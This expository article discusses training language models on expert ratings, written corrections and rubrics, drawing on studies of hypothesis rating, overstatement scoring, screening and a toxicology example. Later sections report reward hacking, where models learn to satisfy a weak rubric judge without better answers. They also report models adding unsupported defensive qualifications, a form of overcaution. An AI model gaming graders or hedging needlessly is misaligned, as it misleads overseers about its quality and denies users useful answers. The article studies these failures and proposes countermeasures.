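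A study of training on ethical dilemmas gives a reason to test such models on unfamiliar tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude on dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced its misconduct on that test but not on separate audits. Training on a dataset about 1/28 the size, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well on the test and better on a broader assessment.

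A suitable test for Yin's model would mix sound claims about both large and trivial effects with claims whose flaws were absent from the training examples. The model should reject the flawed claims, accept the sound ones, and point out which effects are too small to justify action.

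## Training on the judgements and criticism of experts

Developers can use experts' judgement to train a model in three ways. Suppose a model summarises drug B's trial by reporting that the drug does not work. A cardiologist could rate that summary 2 out of 10, or pick a better one. They could instead write a correction, pointing out that the confidence interval includes important benefits. Or they could write a criterion for all such summaries, such as "compares the confidence interval with the smallest important difference", and let another model apply it.

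| Form of judgement | What the expert supplies | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings or preferences | A score for an answer, or a choice between two | Matching the expert's scores or choices |
| Written criticism | An explanation of what is wrong with an answer | Reproducing the corrected reasoning and decision |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria | Answers that a model judge marks as meeting the criteria |

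### Ratings from thousands of scientists

The survey in which Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose null hypotheses also produced training data. Each scientist rated five model-written hypotheses about the question in their own recent paper, scoring them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Bao and colleagues then paired ratings from the same scientist, so that the model never had to compare a harsh rater's 4 with a generous rater's 7.

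They used these pairs to train Qwen3-14B as a *reward model*, which gives each hypothesis a score s. The scores imply a probability that a scientist will prefer hypothesis A to hypothesis B:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If the reward model scores hypothesis A two points higher than hypothesis B, the predicted probability that a scientist would choose A is 88%. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices scientists actually made, and moves the scores further apart when the ratings differed more. A developer can then use the reward model to grade another model's hypotheses.

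The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

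Bao and colleagues report that their models beat the strongest existing judges by up to 27%, and by 14 percentage points on average. The test format exaggerates the advantage over general language models such as o4-mini, because these often give both hypotheses nearly the same rating, which makes it hard to pick a winner. Language models were right 53% to 61% of the time when the researchers asked them to compare two hypotheses directly, although their choices changed when the question was reworded.

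Training on one quality did not carry over to the others. Models trained only on novelty ratings picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A single model trained on all three kinds of rating did as well as the specialised ones, so one model can learn several qualities if experts rate each of them. By the same logic, a developer who collects ratings only of how strong the evidence is should not expect the model to learn how much a result matters.

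### Peer reviews as a guide to overstatement

Peer reviewers already write a great deal of criticism, some of it about claims that go too far. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, used reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, to build training data on overstatement:

1. They collected 872 papers, keeping only those to which every reviewer had given the same overall score.
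2. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, and found the evidence for each claim in the rest of the paper.
3. The models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the evidence alone and then again with each peer review.
4. James and colleagues trained smaller models to reproduce these scores from the claim and its evidence.

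The reviewers never scored a claim themselves. They criticised whole papers, and the eight models converted that criticism into scores.

Training helped a lot by the study's own measure, a coefficient of agreement where 1 is perfect. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.323 to 0.578 on papers it had not seen, while the best untrained models, including GPT-5-mini, reached 0.493. But the test scores were averages from the same eight models, so the gain shows that a small model can learn to imitate the panel. Whether it also agrees better with experts depends on how well the panel's scores match expert judgement. In the only human check of those scores, two people with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, which is encouraging but imprecise because the sample was so small.

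The peer reviews raised the average score by only 0.028, but 51% of scores rose and 33% fell. Reviews tended to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest ones, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A claim that gets an unusually low score by chance will usually score higher the next time, whether or not the model has read a review. Scoring the claims twice without a review would have shown how much of the change was noise. The models agreed with one another more after reading the reviews, but people and models often agree more after reading the same opinion.

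James and colleagues also reworded one claim several times without changing the evidence. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The model can detect wording that is too strong, but it might still give "drug A significantly lowers blood pressure" a score near zero, because the trial supports every word of that sentence.

### Written corrections of a model's reasoning

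A score can show that an answer is bad but not why. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' explanations of its mistakes. The model used titles and abstracts to decide which studies should get a full reading for a systematic review of how researchers establish causes of death. A study qualified if it reported what people had died of, but not if it only predicted who would die.

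An open DeepSeek model first screened 3,833 articles, writing out its reasoning without seeing the experts' decisions. It disagreed with the experts on 1,346 articles, and for each of these an expert wrote a note explaining what the reasoning had missed or misread. Agarwal and colleagues then trained a smaller DeepSeek model on the original reasoning, the expert's note and the correct decision, in that order. Where the first model had agreed with the experts, they left its reasoning unchanged. The smaller model learned by imitating these texts and received no separate reward for a correct decision.

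The table shows the results on 1,000 new articles, of which 166 were eligible.

| Model | Eligible studies missed | Ineligible studies included |
|---|---|---|
| CARF | 6 | 119 |
| Trained on the first model's reasoning and decisions, with no expert input | 6 | 325 |
| Trained on experts' decisions only | 15 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no extra training | 13 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no extra training | 10 | 149 |

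An expert who didn't know which model had included which article then classed each mistaken inclusion as clearly ineligible or ambiguous. CARF avoided 68% of the clearly ineligible inclusions made by the model without expert input, but only 50% of the ambiguous ones (p = 0.007). Expert feedback therefore seems to have helped less with the ambiguous articles, which are harder to judge.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the notes from that of the correct decisions. CARF had both, while the model without expert input had learned from the first model's decisions, about a third of which were wrong by the experts' standard. Keeping half of the ambiguous articles may also be sensible caution, since an article counted as ambiguous if a careful reviewer could reasonably have sent it for a full reading. Caution is especially reasonable in screening, where a missed study is not recovered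 later and an unnecessary one only adds some reading time.

A better test of the notes is to remove some of them while keeping all the correct decisions. The model missed 13 eligible studies when trained with 100 notes, and 6 when trained with either 500 or all 1,346. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The notes also seem to have taught the model to revise its first judgements. It often began by arguing for inclusion, then identified a problem and reversed its position. When it did this with an ineligible article, it wrongly included the article only 1% of the time, compared with 21% otherwise. But it also missed six eligible studies, four of which it had correctly judged eligible at first and then rejected. A model trained on criticism of inflated claims could likewise begin to reject sound ones.

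Agarwal and colleagues had earlier tried replacing most of the expert notes with explanations written by a model that was told the correct decision. A model trained on those explanations and 66 expert notes missed 7 eligible studies but included 178 ineligible ones. A model given the answer can write a plausible justification for it without learning how to reach it from the evidence.

### Rubrics that a model judge applies

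Ratings and corrections each apply to one answer. A rubric can grade any number of new answers, which makes it better suited to reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers and training makes the better ones more probable. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own list of criteria, usually seven or eight. A model judge marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0), and each has a weight w:

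reward = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria covering common mistakes to avoid had a weight of 0.9. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of 10, which worked slightly better.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers in place of expert advice. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a model trained on the judge's overall marks without a rubric, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more convincing in one respect, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. The model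 may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, which would not help it on multiple-choice questions.

A separate experiment used HealthBench questions for training and compared different sources of rubrics.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
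| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a good answer. Experts could therefore supply good answers, which many datasets already contain, and let a model write the rubrics, though somebody should still check them. One published chemistry question asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a garbling of "emulsifiers". Its rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a model that pointed out the error could score lower than one that invented an explanation.

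Experts can also write one rubric for a whole task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for a model that rewrites questions to help a search system find the right documents. The researchers, who work for the investment company Vanguard, used four steps:

1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades.
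2. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning (35% of the score), keeping names and other key details (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%).
3. They checked that a model judge using the rubric ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had.
4. They trained the model on a blend of the rubric score and an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

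Graded scores give the model something to learn from more often than pass-or-fail scores do. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing a pass-or-fail test, all eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9^8), so the model often learns nothing from the hardest questions. In the experiment, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups with a pass-or-fail reward, compared with about 44% with the blended reward.

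The trained model's searches put an answer among the top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the model with the pass-or-fail reward. Searching with the original question succeeded 71.9% of the time, so the training improved on that by only about two points. The automatic measure brought no improvement without the experts' rubric. Bansal and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions, so its value in a specialised field such as finance is still uncertain.

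### A sample rubric for a toxicology summary

None of these experiments was designed to reward a model for judging whether an effect is large enough to matter. A toxicologist could write a rubric for that, based on the checks toxicologists already use.

Imagine a 90-day study in which rats eat a substance at three doses. Compared with controls, their livers are 3% heavier at the low dose, 7% at the middle dose and 15% at the high dose, with much the same pattern in both sexes. Only the high-dose difference is statistically significant, and it lies outside the range of the laboratory's historical controls. A short rubric might be:

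| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct size of the difference | 3 |
| Compares the difference correctly with historical controls | 2 |
| Describes correctly how the difference changes with dose | 2 |
| Dismisses an effect that is consistent across doses or sexes | −4 |

The reward is the total divided by 7, the highest possible score. Now take two sentences that a model might write:

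- **Sentence 1:** "Liver weight was significantly higher only at the high dose (p = 0.01), an isolated finding of no biological relevance."
- **Sentence 2:** "Liver weight rose with dose in both sexes, by 3%, 7% and 15%, and the high-dose increase was outside the historical range."

Sentence 1 gets no points for size, historical controls or dose, and loses four points for dismissing a consistent effect. Its reward is −4/7, or −0.57. Its mistake about dose is dichotomania, because it treats the non-significant 7% increase as no increase. Sentence 2 gets all seven points, so its reward is 1.

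Yet readers can't tell from Sentence 2 whether a 15% increase matters. The rubric needs a fifth criterion, worth perhaps three points, for comparing the difference with a threshold that experts set beforehand. If they had nothing more specific, they could use EFSA's default of 5%. With this criterion added, Sentence 2 would score 7 out of 10, and adding "well above the 5% threshold for concern" would bring it to 10.

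The penalty also needs to be written carefully. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the models writing the rubrics could not predict which mistakes mattered. Toxicologists have seen assessors explain away inconvenient results, so they may write such penalties better than models do.

### High scores without better answers

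A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without improving. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with one judge and rechecked the answers with three stronger ones. On medical questions, all three stronger judges at first rejected 39% of the criteria that a model had newly learned to meet according to its training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Later in training, they rejected 65%.

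The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. In the liver study example, such a judge might give Sentence 1 two points for describing the change with dose because the sentence mentions "the high dose". Splitting criteria so that each covers one thing should help. A better judge also helps, and with GPT-OSS-120B the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

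Even with that judge, training made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred those of the model before training. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so a model could raise its score by including more. The toxicology rubric has the same weakness, because only one of its criteria takes points away.

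*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of rubric criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. These methods can remove loopholes, but the rubric may still lack a criterion that no expert thought of, such as a threshold for practical importance.

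Hedging is the most important loophole in marking for overstatement. If a model adds "although a problem with the diet cannot be excluded" to Sentence 2, the sentence still gets full marks, even though nothing in the study points to such a problem. A model that adds a doubt to every result will rarely be useful, even though it rarely overstates anything.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found this habit in recent OpenAI models. They asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from computer-science papers so that they would hold up under peer review, and counted the qualifications that had no support in the original text. In paragraphs analysing results, the authors' own versions had 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's had 0.08 and GPT-6-astra's had 1.30. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. They found that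 most of the claims it withdrew had been overstated, but most of the qualifications it added were redundant.

AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same revisions harder to read. A developer who used an AI reviewer as the training judge could therefore reward useless caution. Whether the models added unsupported qualifications also depended heavily on the request, and they added almost none when asked only to polish the text.

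The best reply is to make the rubric penalise unsupported doubt as well as unsupported confidence. Liao and colleagues' distinction suggests a workable rule that a qualification should point to a limitation in the evidence. Applied too strictly, this rule would penalise a model for noticing a confounder that the researchers had missed. The rubric could accept such a doubt if the answer explains why the factor is likely to matter, as EFSA's pesticide panel asks of critics. Developers should also include plenty of sound, important results in training and testing, which helps against over-refusal too. As another safeguard, they can ask for probabilities and grade them with a proper scoring rule, since a model that always answers 50% scores poorly.

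### Experts who disagree

A model can't match every expert if the experts contradict one another. Bao and colleagues compared pairs of papers submitted to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which was better only 61% of the time. They point out that their reward model exceeds this figure, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a reviewer. Suppose each reviewer matches the consensus of the field with probability a, and reviewers make their errors independently. Two of them then agree with probability:

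a² + (1 − a)²

At 61% agreement, a model that knew the consensus perfectly would match a single reviewer about 73% of the time. The reward model's 62% to 69% is lower, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers and the scientists judged hypotheses.

Developers often keep expert disagreement out of their data. James and colleagues kept only papers with unanimous scores, and Agarwal and colleagues had a single expert write each correction. This makes the data cleaner, but it can hide the cases where a model most needs to learn that the answer is uncertain. It is better to keep several experts' judgements and train the model to predict how they divide. If six out of ten toxicologists would call a change adverse, the model should learn to predict that 60% would.

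Experts may agree that a drug lowers blood pressure by 1 mmHg and disagree only about whether that is worthwhile. Asking them separately about the size of the effect and the smallest effect they consider worthwhile would reveal this, but a single rating of the summary would not. Experts can also settle some disagreements by discussing the criteria beforehand, which helped the panel of drug-safety experts.

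### Critics who share the field's habits

Experts can all agree and still be wrong. Many researchers, including some who teach statistics, misread p-values. If these experts write the corrections, a model could learn to report that drug B has no effect, and could make this error more consistently than it did before training. Bansal and colleagues warn that the blind spots of a rubric's writers affect every answer graded with it.

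Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses as more probable and more feasible when those hypotheses resembled their own. This preference may be partly justified, since the scientists presumably had reasons for their hypotheses. But a reward model trained on such ratings can't separate good reasons from attachment to an idea, and it will also preserve the opinions held when the ratings were made, even after the field's views have changed.

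Developers can test experts before relying on them. They could show each expert the same trial with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, or ask for a verdict on drugs A to D, and give less weight to those who go by the significance labels. Bringing in a statistician or someone from another field might also help, though statisticians make some of the same mistakes. Where experiments have known outcomes, developers can check experts' predictions without depending on anyone's opinion, but this won't show whether the experts are right about which results matter.

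### The cost of expert time

Training CARF's final model took about 1.6 hours on one graphics processor, but 1,346 notes at five minutes each would take an expert 112 hours, plus the time to screen more than 5,000 articles. Claude Sonnet 5 came fairly close to the trained model's performance without any of this work. Agarwal and colleagues accept that an untrained model may be better for some reviews, but for others, finding seven more eligible studies out of 166 would be worth the money.

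Developers can save expert time by asking for notes only where a model and an expert disagree, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Stopping at 500 notes would have saved about 70 of those 112 hours without missing any more eligible studies. Rubrics may save more, since Bansal and colleagues needed only about 100 graded examples, but their task was narrow. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model did worse with one generic rubric for every medical question than with a separate rubric for each, because the general criteria missed what mattered in particular cases.

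Experts' time is probably best spent setting thresholds for practical importance. Once toxicologists agree how much heavier a rat's liver must be before they worry, a developer can use that figure to grade every summary of a liver-weight result. Someone who understands livers has to choose the threshold, say a 5% increase, but a model can then check whether a summary compares an observed increase of 15% with it.
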